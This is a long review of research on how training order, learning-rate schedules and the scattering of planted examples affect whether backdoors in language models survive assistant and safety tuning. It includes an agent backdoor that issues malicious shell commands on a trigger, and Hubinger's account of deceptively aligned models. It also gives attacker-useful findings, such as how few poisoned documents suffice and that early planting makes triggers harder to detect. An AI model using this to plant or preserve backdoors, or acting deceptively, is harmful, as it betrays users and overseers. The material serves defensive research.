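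The formula can also be used to predict which order is better for a given purpose. The dot product of the weight difference and the gradient of a target loss estimates how much the swap changes that loss. Sweeney used this estimate to choose between two orders before running either. With one step per dataset, the choice was right in 98.1% of instruction-tuning trials. In 1,020 trials on a Llama model, it was right 81.5% of the time at 20 steps per dataset and 65.3% at 50, compared with 50% for guessing. So a calculation made at the start of training predicts the outcome less reliably as the stages get longer, even if the order itself matters more.

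These results are for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that these averages make the order effect proportional to η instead of η². The optimiser applies only part of each gradient immediately and spreads the rest over later steps. By the end of one 16-step example, it had applied 81.5% of the first gradient and 10% of the last. Reordering the data therefore changes how much of each gradient is applied by the end of training.

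This effect matters less when stages are long. With simple momentum, where each step keeps 90% of the running average, the weights that Sweeney derives add up to at most about 9η times the difference between the two gradients, however long the stages are. The curvature term keeps growing and would eventually exceed that limit. The prediction method is unreliable with AdamW, however. *Commutator Memory* reports that the plain formula picked the better order in only 46.7% to 57.1% of trials with that optimizer.

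Shuffling the examples within a stage also adds noise to any comparison. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random shuffles of each. If he had compared just one shuffle of each mixture, the difference would have had the opposite sign from the average difference in 16.5% of cases at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 43.7% at 2 × 10⁻⁴. The two mixtures differed very little on average, which makes reversals likely. Still, an experimenter who runs each stage order only once can't distinguish a small order effect from the effect of shuffling.

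### What a swap leaves behind, and for how long

Suppose both one-weight models, at −1 and 1, now train on A and B together. The average of the two losses has its minimum at 0, and each step multiplies each model's distance from 0 by 0.9. After 50 steps, the gap between the models has fallen from 2 to about 0.01. Shared later training removes almost all of the effect of order here because the combined loss has a single minimum and curves upwards along the models' only weight.

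A large model has many directions in weight space along which the loss on a given dataset is almost flat, so training on that dataset does little to remove a difference between two models along those directions. This matters for backdoors because the triggered behaviour may depend on directions in which the loss on safety data without the trigger is almost flat.

*Commutator Memory* tested whether the order of two training steps can be identified from the resulting weights. Four models, ranging from 1 to 8 billion weights, took one plain gradient step on each of two text sources, such as code and news, in both orders. Projecting the difference between the two resulting models onto the commutator correctly identified which model came from which order in 66 of 72 cases. Given only one of the two resulting models, the method was right 78% of the time for Qwen-3-4B and no better than chance for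 the other three.

The predicted effect on outputs fell on very few tokens; in code and legal text, for example, it fell mostly on single digits. When Sweeney gave the ten most harmful tokens less weight during training of Qwen-3-4B, the gap in loss between the orders shrank by a median of 32%, while doing the same to control tokens had almost no effect. An average over a broad benchmark could easily miss an order effect this narrow, and it could also miss one confined to a triggered phrase.

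Sweeney then continued training both versions of Qwen-3-4B on identical batches from a third source. A median of 27% of the original trace remained after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. These medians cover the 18 of 20 runs that initially had a trace. They measure only one direction in the weights, so the two models could still differ even when the figure was low. In both runs that compared code with legal text, the trace reversed sign within four updates and stayed large.

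None of the data contained a planted behaviour, and Sweeney explicitly doesn't claim that the trace lets anyone retrieve one. A backdoor could survive after the trace of its position in training had faded, or a clear trace could remain in a model that never produced the behaviour.

### Recency

The commutator shows that order matters, but not whether early or late training has more influence. The simplest possibility is recency, where the last stage dominates because nothing has overwritten it yet. Recency is the only effect in the one-weight example.

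Based on recency alone, the behaviour should survive better in the after order than in the before order, because less training comes between insertion and the test. The joint order should fall in between, because only safety training follows the joint stage, but most of the insertion examples appear before that stage ends. The differences between the orders should shrink as safety training gets longer, because assistant tuning then makes up a smaller share of the training the behaviour has to survive.

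Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found that language models' internal activations contain information about how recently the models were trained on something. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with invented ones, divided the people into six groups, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions and answers about each group in turn, for five epochs per group. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to tell names in one group from names in another. The probes separated the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy on names they had never seen, compared with 50% by chance.

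The average activations for the six groups also lay along a line in training order. Training on one group again as a seventh stage moved it to the "most recent" end, so the signal doesn't reflect when the model was first trained on a name. Training on one group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it towards that end, so the signal doesn't depend only on timing. The size of the activations and the model's confidence didn't account for the signal.

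The trace of training order was surprisingly durable. After 30 more epochs on all six groups shuffled together, which gave no training signal to keep them apart, the probes still separated the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. A model can also be trained to use this information. When fine-tuned further to say which of two stages a name came from, it answered correctly for about 80% of the names left out of that extra training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models do this in ordinary use.

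The probes detect when a model learned about a name, not whether it can still answer questions about that person. A model could retain a detectable trace of an early backdoor without ever producing the behaviour. Safety training may also teach a model to stop doing what an earlier stage taught it. None of the stages here did that, because the six groups were compatible with one another.

### Primacy

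Early training can have the advantage if it shapes the features that later stages reuse, an effect called primacy. Under primacy, survival should be highest in the before order, because assistant tuning would build on features that already respond to the trigger. In the after order, insertion has to use features that assistant tuning has already shaped. Survival in the joint order would again be in between, because both kinds of data shape the features at once.

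The primacy argument is stronger for behaviours planted during pretraining than for ones inserted into a finished base model. In the second case, a few hundred examples come after trillions of tokens of text, so they are early only relative to assistant tuning.

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) studied how early data affects later learning in models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. For the first half of training, each model saw either English or another corpus (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). The second half was the same whichever corpus came first, with three English updates for every update on the other corpus. At all three sizes, the models that began with the other corpus ended with a higher loss on English, meaning they predicted English text less well than the models that began with English.

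Changing the order here also changed the amount of English. A model that began with English spent 87.5% of its updates on English, against 37.5% for a model that didn't, so it trained more than twice as much on the tested data. Harwani and Zheng judged each half long enough for training to largely converge, which would limit the benefit of the extra training. But the largest model saw only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or 1.4 bytes per weight, which is very little by current pretraining standards. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the amount of English rather than when it came in training.

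Their smaller experiments on image classifiers come closer to isolating primacy. They trained networks for 30,000 updates on images with random labels and then for 120,000 updates mainly on correctly labelled ones. A comparison group had the correct labels from the start. Narrow networks that began with random labels were still clearly worse at the real task after their performance had stopped improving. Wide networks did almost equally well either way. The narrow ones also reused more of the units that had responded most strongly in the first phase, which suggests they lacked spare capacity to learn the real task separately.

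By the end, the networks had mostly lost the random labels they had memorised in the first phase, though that early data still affected how well they learned the real task. This kind of primacy effect therefore doesn't show that an early behaviour survives later training. A planted behaviour might disappear during safety training and still leave the model harder to train, or it might survive without affecting later learning.

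Mixing the data reduced the harm. In the language models, Harwani and Zheng replaced 30% of updates throughout training with updates on English examples from the later data. For models that had begun with another corpus, this lowered both the final English loss and the average loss over both corpora. This fits the expectation that joint training makes a model less sensitive to order, but the amount of data changed here too, because the early mixing gave those models more English.

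### Different solutions with equal loss

Recency and primacy effects each favour one end of the sequence. Order can also matter when several sets of weights fit the later data equally well and the earlier stage determines which of them the model reaches.

In a model with two weights, u and v, and a loss of ½(u + v − 1)², any weights that sum to 1 give zero loss. Gradient descent always changes u and v by the same amount, so training never alters u − v. A model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), while one that starts at (1, 0) stays there. Further training on the same data won't change either result. If the output on triggered prompts depends on u − v, an earlier stage has set that difference, and training on this loss can't change it.

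Solutions can also lie in separate valleys instead of along one flat line. If the valleys are stable, according to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), further training would undo a small push by returning the model to the bottom of the same valley. A push strong enough to take the model over the ridge would cause a lasting change.

On this account, neither order generally makes the behaviour more likely to survive. In the before order, insertion may help decide which valley assistant tuning leads to. In the after order, the model has already settled in a valley, and a small insertion set may fail to move it far enough for the behaviour to last. Joint training fits both kinds of data from the start, and safety training will disturb the resulting solution only if the new examples conflict with it. The spread of results over repeated runs would help distinguish this account from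 recency and primacy. Under recency or primacy, survival rates would probably shift gradually with the amount of training, whereas with stable valleys the behaviour would probably survive almost fully in some runs and vanish in others.

### High and low path dependence

AI safety researchers were debating how much the path training takes matters before anyone had trained a sleeper agent. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) considers models that behave well during training only because they have worked out that this will let them pursue other aims later. Such a model looks the same in training as an aligned one, so which of the two emerges depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

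In his account, if path dependence is high, different training runs can produce very different models, and predicting the result requires following the order in which a model learns things. If it is low, similar training processes all reach essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

This difference changes Hubinger's argument about deception. Under high path dependence, suppose a model learns exactly the right goal before it understands that it is being trained. Deception would then not improve its training score, so training would not favour it. If the model understands its training first, it has information about what training rewards that its rough goals don't yet reflect. Training can close that gap by making the model care about the intended goal, or by making it pursue that goal as a means to something else. He thinks a model is very unlikely to perfect a complex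 goal before it understands its training. However, his argument is about the order in which a model picks up ideas, which developers control only indirectly when they arrange the stages of training.

He cites two findings as evidence for high path dependence. When BERT, an early language model, was fine-tuned repeatedly on the same data, some of the models generalised in the same way and others very differently. Reinforcement learning also often succeeds with one random seed and fails with another. His evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, where a network seems to learn nothing general for a long time and then arrives at an exact algorithm. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches particular solutions about as often as randomly sampling weights and keeping only the samples that fit the data. He treated the two cases as ends of a continuum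 and, in 2022, leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

Grokking may be weaker evidence than it looks. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) compared networks that grokked three simple tasks with networks that learned them steadily. Both groups learned the same features but encoded them differently, so they might respond differently to further training, as the matched branches in *Similar Models Learn Differently* did.

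*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a companion to Hubinger's talk, splits path dependence into separate questions, such as how much repeated runs vary, whether early interventions last, and whether the circuits a network forms early survive. These questions can have different answers. Repeated runs could all reach the same result even though each one destroys its early circuits, and a backdoor planted early would then be lost every time.

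One reader of that post noted that induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes, which suggests low path dependence. Another cited "ossification", where pretraining makes a network worse at learning from later data, as a sign of high path dependence. A third doubted that one answer could hold for all of machine learning and suggested asking about each training process separately. This reader also pointed out that low path dependence is hard to establish, because it means showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. This is even harder with backdoors, since two models might agree on every prompt a tester tries and differ only when the trigger is present.

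## Experiments that move the same examples earlier or later

If recency dominates, a behaviour planted late in training should survive better than one planted early, and if primacy dominates, it should survive worse. A test of this would keep every training example the same and change only when the model trains on the planted ones. Few published experiments on backdoors come close to this, and the best of them is in an appendix to a paper about a different question.

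### At the start, at the end, or spread throughout

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mainly asked how many planted examples a backdoor needs. In their fine-tuning experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through assistant tuning, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each dataset contained the planted examples, an equal number of refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and harmless instructions. They trained the model for one pass over each dataset, in batches of 32, at a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

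In the position test, Souly and colleagues put the planted examples and their matching refusals in a block at the start of fine-tuning, in a block at the end, or shuffled in with the other data. They used datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples and report the median of five runs for each setting. All three positions come after assistant tuning, so the test doesn't compare planting the examples before assistant tuning with planting them after it.

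Shuffling worked best at both dataset sizes. A curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to their shuffled runs gives an idea of the rates. For k planted examples among n in total,

triggered rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

With 20 planted examples, the formula gives 61% for a dataset of 1,000, 55% for 10,000 and 49% for 100,000. With 100 planted examples, it gives 86% at all three sizes. The paper warns that other formulas could fit about as well, so these figures are only a rough guide.

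A block of 100 or more planted examples at the end worked about as well as shuffling, but a block of 20 failed. The results for the start are less clear. According to the appendix's main text, 20 planted examples were enough at the start, but the caption to the plots for both dataset sizes describes the start position as "mostly ineffective". These can both be true, because the text compares start and end when planted examples are scarce, while the caption summarizes the start position over the whole range. Together they suggest that a small block leaves more of the behaviour in place at the start than at the end, and that a large block works much better at the end than at the start. They don't show that 20 early examples produce a dependable backdoor.

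When planted examples come at the start of training, the triggered rate also depends on when training stops. When harmless training continued after an early block of planted examples, the rate fell to nearly zero by 100,000 examples, regardless of the block's size. (The caption equates this with 32,000 steps, but in batches of 32 it would be about 3,100.) None of the harmless examples contradicted the planted behaviour. In a separate experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples that directly contradicted a planted behaviour were enough to cut its triggered rate below 30%.

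### Learning a behaviour and keeping it

The final triggered rate depends on how much of the behaviour the model learned and how much of it survived later training. Let L be the triggered rate just after insertion and S the fraction of L that remains after later training. The final rate is L_start × S for a block placed at the start and L_end for a block placed at the end, which has no training after it.

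With 20 planted examples, the start block did better, so L_start × S was larger than L_end. Harmless training is unlikely to strengthen a backdoor, so S is probably at most 1, which would mean the model learned more from the start block than from the end block. If harmless training removed half of the behaviour, the model must have learned more than twice as much from the start block. With 100 planted examples, the model probably learns the behaviour almost completely in either position, so the end block does better because no harmless training follows it to weaken the behaviour.

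Recency explains the result for large blocks. The small early block has the advantage because the model learns from it more easily. Primacy doesn't explain this advantage, since the early behaviour later fades.

Souly and colleagues reason similarly. Only the harmless training separates the two positions, so it must make 20 examples too few to create a backdoor, without completely erasing one that 20 examples have already created. They therefore call the result path dependence, though they say they have no good explanation for it. They guess that harmless training shifts the weights to a point from which the behaviour is harder to learn, and note in support that the end block needed fewer planted examples in the 1,000-example runs, where less harmless training came before it.

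The optimiser may be part of the explanation. The small end block's 20 planted examples and 20 refusals fill little more than one batch, so the block lasts only one or two training steps. Sweeney showed that AdamW delays most of each gradient's effect. If these runs used AdamW, training stopped before most of the small block's gradient had taken effect. A block with 100 planted examples lasts about six steps and would lose a smaller share. Training for a few dozen more steps on harmless examples after the end block would test this. The delay can't fully explain the result, though, because it doesn't account for why more harmless training beforehand raises the number of planted examples needed.

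Prior clean training doesn't always slow learning, since checkpoints from different points in pretraining learned another backdoor equally fast when the learning rate was the same. Models that have learned a behaviour equally well can lose it at different speeds. Souly and colleagues trained a language-switching backdoor into a 6.9-billion-parameter base model in three ways, varying the density of planted examples in the batches that contained them and how often those batches came. All three versions switched languages nearly 100% of the time when the trigger was present. During further clean pretraining, their rates fell differently, and one version that lost more than another at first had the higher rate of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause.

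### A falling learning rate reverses the result

Most developers lower the learning rate as training goes on. When Souly and colleagues repeated the position test with a rate that fell linearly from 5 × 10⁻⁵, examples shuffled throughout training still worked and examples placed at the start were still mostly ineffective, but examples placed at the end now failed too. They attribute the failure at the end to the small learning rate there.

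If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, a block of 100 planted examples and 100 refusals at the end of a 10,000-example run trains at an average rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the starting rate. In a 1,000-example run, the same block takes up the last fifth of training, and its average rate is a tenth of the starting rate.

Lower learning rates also made the backdoor harder to learn in the runs that held the rate constant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch language when it saw a trigger. At the highest learning rate, they needed 20 planted examples to make the model switch more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. At the lowest, which was a sixteenth of the highest, they needed 90.

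With the data in the same order, an experimenter would therefore conclude that late planted examples work well if they used only the constant learning rate, but hardly work at all if they used only the falling one. Comparisons between whole stages have the same problem, because moving a block of examples from the end of one stage to the start of the next can multiply its learning rate many times over.

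### Why spreading the examples helps

Shuffling changes the average position of the planted examples and also spreads them over more training steps. In a 10,000-example run, 20 shuffled examples fall into nearly 20 different batches, so nearly 20 steps include one. When the same examples are in a block, only one or two steps include any. Souly and colleagues saw a related pattern in pretraining, where the model needed more planted examples when they were packed more densely into batches. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on planted data before it learns the behaviour.

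Mixing may also help by providing clean examples that contrast with the planted ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on only 5,000 examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt, and it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name and on none of the others. Training on the 5,000 planted examples alone for as many steps still gave 0%, so the extra training steps don't explain the difference.

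Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the planted data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can attribute the behaviour to either, and it tends to choose the task because the task takes up more of the prompt. Clean examples of the same task rule that out. For n_p planted and n_c clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the model learns to show on the trigger is

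1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the planted one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values they use for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 planted examples alone give 0.03, and adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples gives 0.76. Unrelated clean data has q = 0 and adds nothing. That agrees with the German experiment, in which general instruction data in place of the matched examples left the rate at 0%.

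Shuffling seems more likely to have done best in the position test because of the number of separate steps than because of contrast. The matching refusals moved with the planted examples, so each block already contained the closest contrast available. But shuffling also mixed in the harmless instructions, which might provide some looser contrast.

Clarke and colleagues always trained on the planted and clean examples together, and their formula has no term for order. Their results leave open whether clean examples in a later stage could bring out a behaviour that the planted examples alone had failed to teach. They also didn't test whether behaviours survive later training, but in one side experiment, a model learned a behaviour and then lost it within a single run. The 4-billion-weight model learned to answer in German with LoRA at every rank they tried. It also learned with full-weight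 training, but in most of those runs the rate of German answers fell back to 0% in later epochs, on the same data.

### Safety training before or after insertion

Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBDGen*, moved the safety training instead of the planted examples. They altered between 1% and 5% of the preference data for Mistral 7B, an older open model, so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. One trigger was the same in every prompt, and another varied with the prompt. They tested the model on 512 prompts and used a reward model trained on unaltered data to classify each answer as harmful or not. The table shows how often answers were classified as harmful when the trigger was present.

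| Trigger | Altered share | No safety training | Safety training first | Safety training after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with the prompt | 1% | 29% | 17% | 22% |
| Varies with the prompt | 3% | 46% | 32% | 35% |
| Varies with the prompt | 4% | 49% | 32% | 35% |
| Varies with the prompt | 5% | 57% | 45% | 47% |
| Fixed | 1% | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| Fixed | 3% | 58% | 50% | 37% |
| Fixed | 4% | 61% | 48% | 43% |
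| Fixed | 5% | 64% | 54% | 44% |

With the varying trigger and 5% altered data, the rate was 57% without safety training, 45% with safety training first and 47% with it afterwards. Each rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points because it was measured on 512 prompts, so the 2-point gap between the two orders doesn't show whether order matters.

But the two orders used different safety training. For "safety training first", Pathmanathan and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned release of Mistral 7B. For "safety training after", they trained the backdoored model for three epochs on Anthropic's harmlessness data. This difference in training could have cancelled out an effect of order. The results were also different for the fixed trigger, where rates were 5 to 13 points lower in three of the four cases when safety training came afterwards.

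Pathmanathan and colleagues also scored how much worse the triggered answers were on average. By that score, safety training helped more when it came afterwards in all eight rows, including the five where it left a higher triggered rate. The similarity between 45% and 47% is therefore weak evidence that order does not matter.

The two columns also measure different things. When safety training comes first, no training follows the insertion of the backdoor, so 45% is how well an already tuned model learned it. When safety training comes afterwards, the result measures survival, which is 47/57, or 0.82, for the varying trigger and 44/64, or 0.69, for the fixed one. A developer deciding when to do safety training cares about the final rate in both cases, but only the second column helps explain how backdoors persist.

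### Reordering the other stages

An experimenter can also keep the backdoor insertion stage fixed and reorder the stages after it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) reversed two later fine-tuning stages on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, and the triggered rate ended at 98% instead of 100%. With rates this close to the maximum, the test provides little evidence about weaker backdoors.

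Ordinary refusal, which has no trigger, is much more sensitive to the order of later stages. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to train two assistant-tuned models on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, with 5,000 examples per task, and measured how many of 240 harmful requests each model complied with. Before this training, Llama 3 8B complied with 5.8% of the requests and Mistral 7B with 52.1%.

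| Order of tasks | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 43.3% | 76.2% |
| Summaries, code, science | 52.1% | 74.6% |
| Code, science, summaries | 33.8% | 73.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 27.9% | 62.5% |
| Summaries, science, code | 24.6% | 67.1% |
| Science, summaries, code | 19.6% | 57.9% |

All six orders weakened refusal, but for Llama the worst result was more than two and a half times the best. Random variation is unlikely to explain this gap, because when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the first order with three random seeds, the Llama results had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Which task came last explains about 90% of the variance among the six Llama results.

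The effect of a task also depended on what came before it. Code training raised Llama's compliance by 24.6 points when it came first, but lowered it by 2.5 and 14.2 points in the two orders where it came last. Refusal may have partly returned, which would mean the earlier tasks had only suppressed it. Alternatively, a model that had just been trained on code may have given less usable answers to harmful requests, which the automatic judge would count as harmless.

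The order effect almost disappeared when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into every stage and also trained the model to match its original predictions on them. With this replay, Llama ended between 0.8% and 2.1% in all six orders, and Mistral between 6.2% and 8.8%. Later training doesn't normally include examples of a backdoor, so the results without replay are the closer comparison. That comparison is still imperfect, because later tasks can easily disturb refusal, which applies to a broad range of requests, but they never contain the cue that a backdoor depends on.

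The order of training data can matter even before a behaviour is trained in. *Similar Models Learn Differently* trained two copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of web text, in opposite orders. Both copies then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO, which trained them to be helpful. On three sets of harmful prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 percentage points in the copy that saw the safety text last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points in the copy that saw it first.

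This well-controlled experiment, with three random seeds per order, shows that order affects how well a behaviour survives, but it moved the safety text rather than the text that taught the behaviour. The safety text made refusal more durable once SFT had taught it, and most of that protection disappeared if 500 million tokens of web text came between the safety text and SFT. The effect may be much smaller in a fully pretrained model. In the paper's main comparison, where each copy was trained on only one of the two texts, the safety text reduced the loss of refusal by 9.1 points when the model had previously trained on 49 billion tokens, and by about 0.5 points after 4 trillion.

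## Behaviours and dispositions taught before assistant tuning

Because pretraining comes first, a behaviour planted then must survive assistant tuning, safety training and often reinforcement learning. It would be the least likely to survive if only the most recent training mattered, and the most likely if only the earliest did. Researchers have now tracked several planted behaviours from pretraining through to the finished model. Others have used pretraining to teach a disposition, a general tendency that needs no trigger, such as preferring honest actions to deceptive ones.

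Most of these experiments lack a matching run with the same data placed after assistant tuning, so they can't measure an order effect directly. They do show how much of an early behaviour lasts to the end of training, and which kinds of later training keep it from lasting.

### Three behaviours that lasted and one that never took hold

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from planted documents. They planted a different behaviour in each of four sets of models. Three of the behaviours depended on a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt word for word, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, favouring one product over a rival or a false answer over a true one, had no trigger. They then trained every model with SFT for helpfulness and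 safety, followed by DPO on the same datasets.

The gibberish behaviour lasted best. After both stages, the models wrote gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger they answered as fluently as clean models. The effect was still clear when planted documents made up only 0.001% of the tokens. The prompt-repeating behaviour also lasted, and in all but the smallest model, the trigger produced more of the prompt than a handwritten request did in a clean model. The planted preferences also shifted the models' comparisons in the intended direction.

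After safety training, the poisoned models complied with harmful requests containing the trigger no more often than clean models did. Zhang and colleagues reject safety training as the explanation, because the poisoned models couldn't reliably comply even before it. With the trigger present, their answers often broke down into incoherent text, so the planted documents had changed the models without teaching them to comply. The models had only a twentieth of the usual pretraining for their type and may have been too weak to learn the behaviour. The final rate was therefore low because the models had learned so little of the behaviour, and we can't infer from it how well they would have kept it.

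The other three results don't include survival figures either. Zhang and colleagues call a behaviour persistent if it has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with a clean model. For the base models, they give sample outputs, not rates. The gibberish behaviour must have survived almost whole, since its final rate is near 100%. The smaller shifts in product preferences could be most of what the models originally learned or what remains of a much stronger preference.

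### Ordinary text and contrary text

Souly and colleagues looked more closely at what the rest of pretraining does to a planted behaviour. They trained three checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on ten batches each of examples that switch from English to German after a trigger. The checkpoints were saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 pretraining batches. All three showed the behaviour strongly after four batches when trained at the same low learning rate, however much clean text they had already been trained on. At each checkpoint's original learning rate, the number of batches needed was about the same, though the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, where the rate was highest.

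They then trained the last checkpoint on five planted batches and finished its pretraining schedule on clean text, which took about 1,000 more steps. The triggered rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it lost about as much between the 10th and 100th steps as between the 100th and 1,000th. If that pattern continued, a behaviour planted halfway through pretraining, with 72,000 steps to go, would lose only about 1.6 times as much as one planted 1,000 steps before the end. That is a long extrapolation, and the higher learning rate in the middle of pretraining could make the behaviour fade faster.

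Further pretraining on clean text also made the trigger more precise. Just after insertion, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but the further training quickly corrected this. Souly and colleagues note that planting the behaviour earlier would help an attacker by making it harder to detect. Measuring only how often the trigger still works would miss this change, because that rate can fall while the behaviour becomes more strictly conditional.

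Planted documents on the open web would probably end up scattered through the training data rather than packed into a few batches. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues scattered them at random and found that 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest model trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Scattering works like replay, because fresh copies keep arriving until close to the end of training. These runs therefore show that clean text in between doesn't prevent learning, but they don't show how long the behaviour would last once the planted documents stopped.

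Training against the behaviour itself had a much stronger effect. German output stood in for harmful output in these experiments, so Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on a "simulated alignment" set of 2,000 German questions with English answers. In some runs, they first instruction-tuned the model on 52,000 examples. The rate of German output in response to the trigger fell almost to zero with or without this earlier tuning.

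This experiment is unusually relevant because the behaviour was trained in first and only some runs then included assistant tuning. But safety training removed nearly all of the behaviour in both cases, so the experiment can't show whether assistant tuning had made it easier or harder to remove. The safety training also taught the model not to answer in German, which was the output the trigger called for. Refusal training similarly targets planted compliance with harmful requests, but it doesn't target planted gibberish so directly, which may be one reason the gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' models survived SFT and DPO so well.

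### A behaviour that appears only after assistant tuning

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tracks a behaviour from one stage to the next most completely. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with planted documents again making up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. They then turned each model into an agent that writes shell commands, with SFT, DPO and GRPO on clean data. The planted behaviour was to issue a malicious command when a trigger appeared. The trigger was either an ordinary string that could turn up in normal work or a rare string that an attacker would have to insert.

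On the main measure, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the command. The table also gives the rate for single attempts. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model and trigger | Measure | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary string | Any of 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4B, ordinary string | Single attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
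| 1.7B, ordinary string | Any of 32 attempts | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 1.7B, ordinary string | Single attempt | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.6B, ordinary string | Any of 32 attempts | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.6B, ordinary string | Single attempt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 4B, rare string | Any of 32 attempts | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| 4B, rare string | Single attempt | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

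In the 4B model with the ordinary string, SFT brought out the behaviour and the next two stages did not change it. The model ended at 92.7% with that string and 10.5% with the rare one. The stages came in the same order in both cases, so the trigger alone produced the ninefold difference. A reader comparing two papers that used different triggers could easily attribute a gap of that size to something else.

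Measured survival also depends on how attempts are scored. A deployed agent may meet a trigger many times, so an attacker would care about the chance of at least one success. But the best of 32 attempts can hide a drop in the success rate of single attempts. In the 1.7B model, survival from the end of SFT to the end of GRPO was 0.93 by the best of 32 attempts and 0.77 by single attempts. In the 4B model with the ordinary string, it was about 1 by either measure.

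The successes also clustered on particular prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had been equally likely to trigger the behaviour, a single-attempt rate of 1.8% would have given a best-of-32 rate of roughly 40%, not the observed 10.5%. An average rate can therefore combine a few prompts where the trigger often works with many where it never does.

#### Why the rate can start low

The researchers think the rate was low after pretraining because the base model hadn't yet learned the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The base models also scored about zero on ordinary shell tasks in this format. A model that can't produce a harmless command on request won't produce a malicious one either, even if it has learned the trigger.

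It helps to split the triggered rate in two:

triggered rate = F × B

Here F is the share of triggered prompts on which the model gives any usable answer, and B is the share of those answers that contain the planted behaviour. As an invented example, suppose SFT raises F from 5% to 95% and lowers B from 80% to 50%. The triggered rate then climbs from 4% to about 48%, close to the single-attempt figures for the 4B model, even though B has fallen by more than a third. The study didn't measure F and B separately, so its figures are compatible with SFT having weakened the behaviour, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

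Survival since insertion makes no sense in such a case. For the 4B model with the ordinary string, it would be 50.9/3.8, or about 13. Measuring from the end of SFT gives a sensible number but leaves out the effect of assistant tuning. An experimenter could avoid this problem by testing the base model in a format it already knows, or by including a few worked examples in the prompt so that it learns the new one.

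Some of Zhang and colleagues' sample outputs support the format explanation. When they prompted their 7B base models in chat formats that had appeared in the planted documents, one model repeated a 50-token prompt exactly and another recommended the planted brand of printer. These are individual examples, not rates, but they show that a base model can exhibit a planted behaviour before any assistant tuning.

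Format doesn't explain everything in the agent study, however. The 30.2% average after pretraining comes from one run at 85.0% and two others at 1.3% and about 4%. So one of the three 4B models could already produce the command in an unfamiliar format when given 32 attempts. The 1.7B models differed only in their random seeds, but their final results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. An experimenter who ran each of two orders once with models like these could see a gap of almost 60 points by chance.

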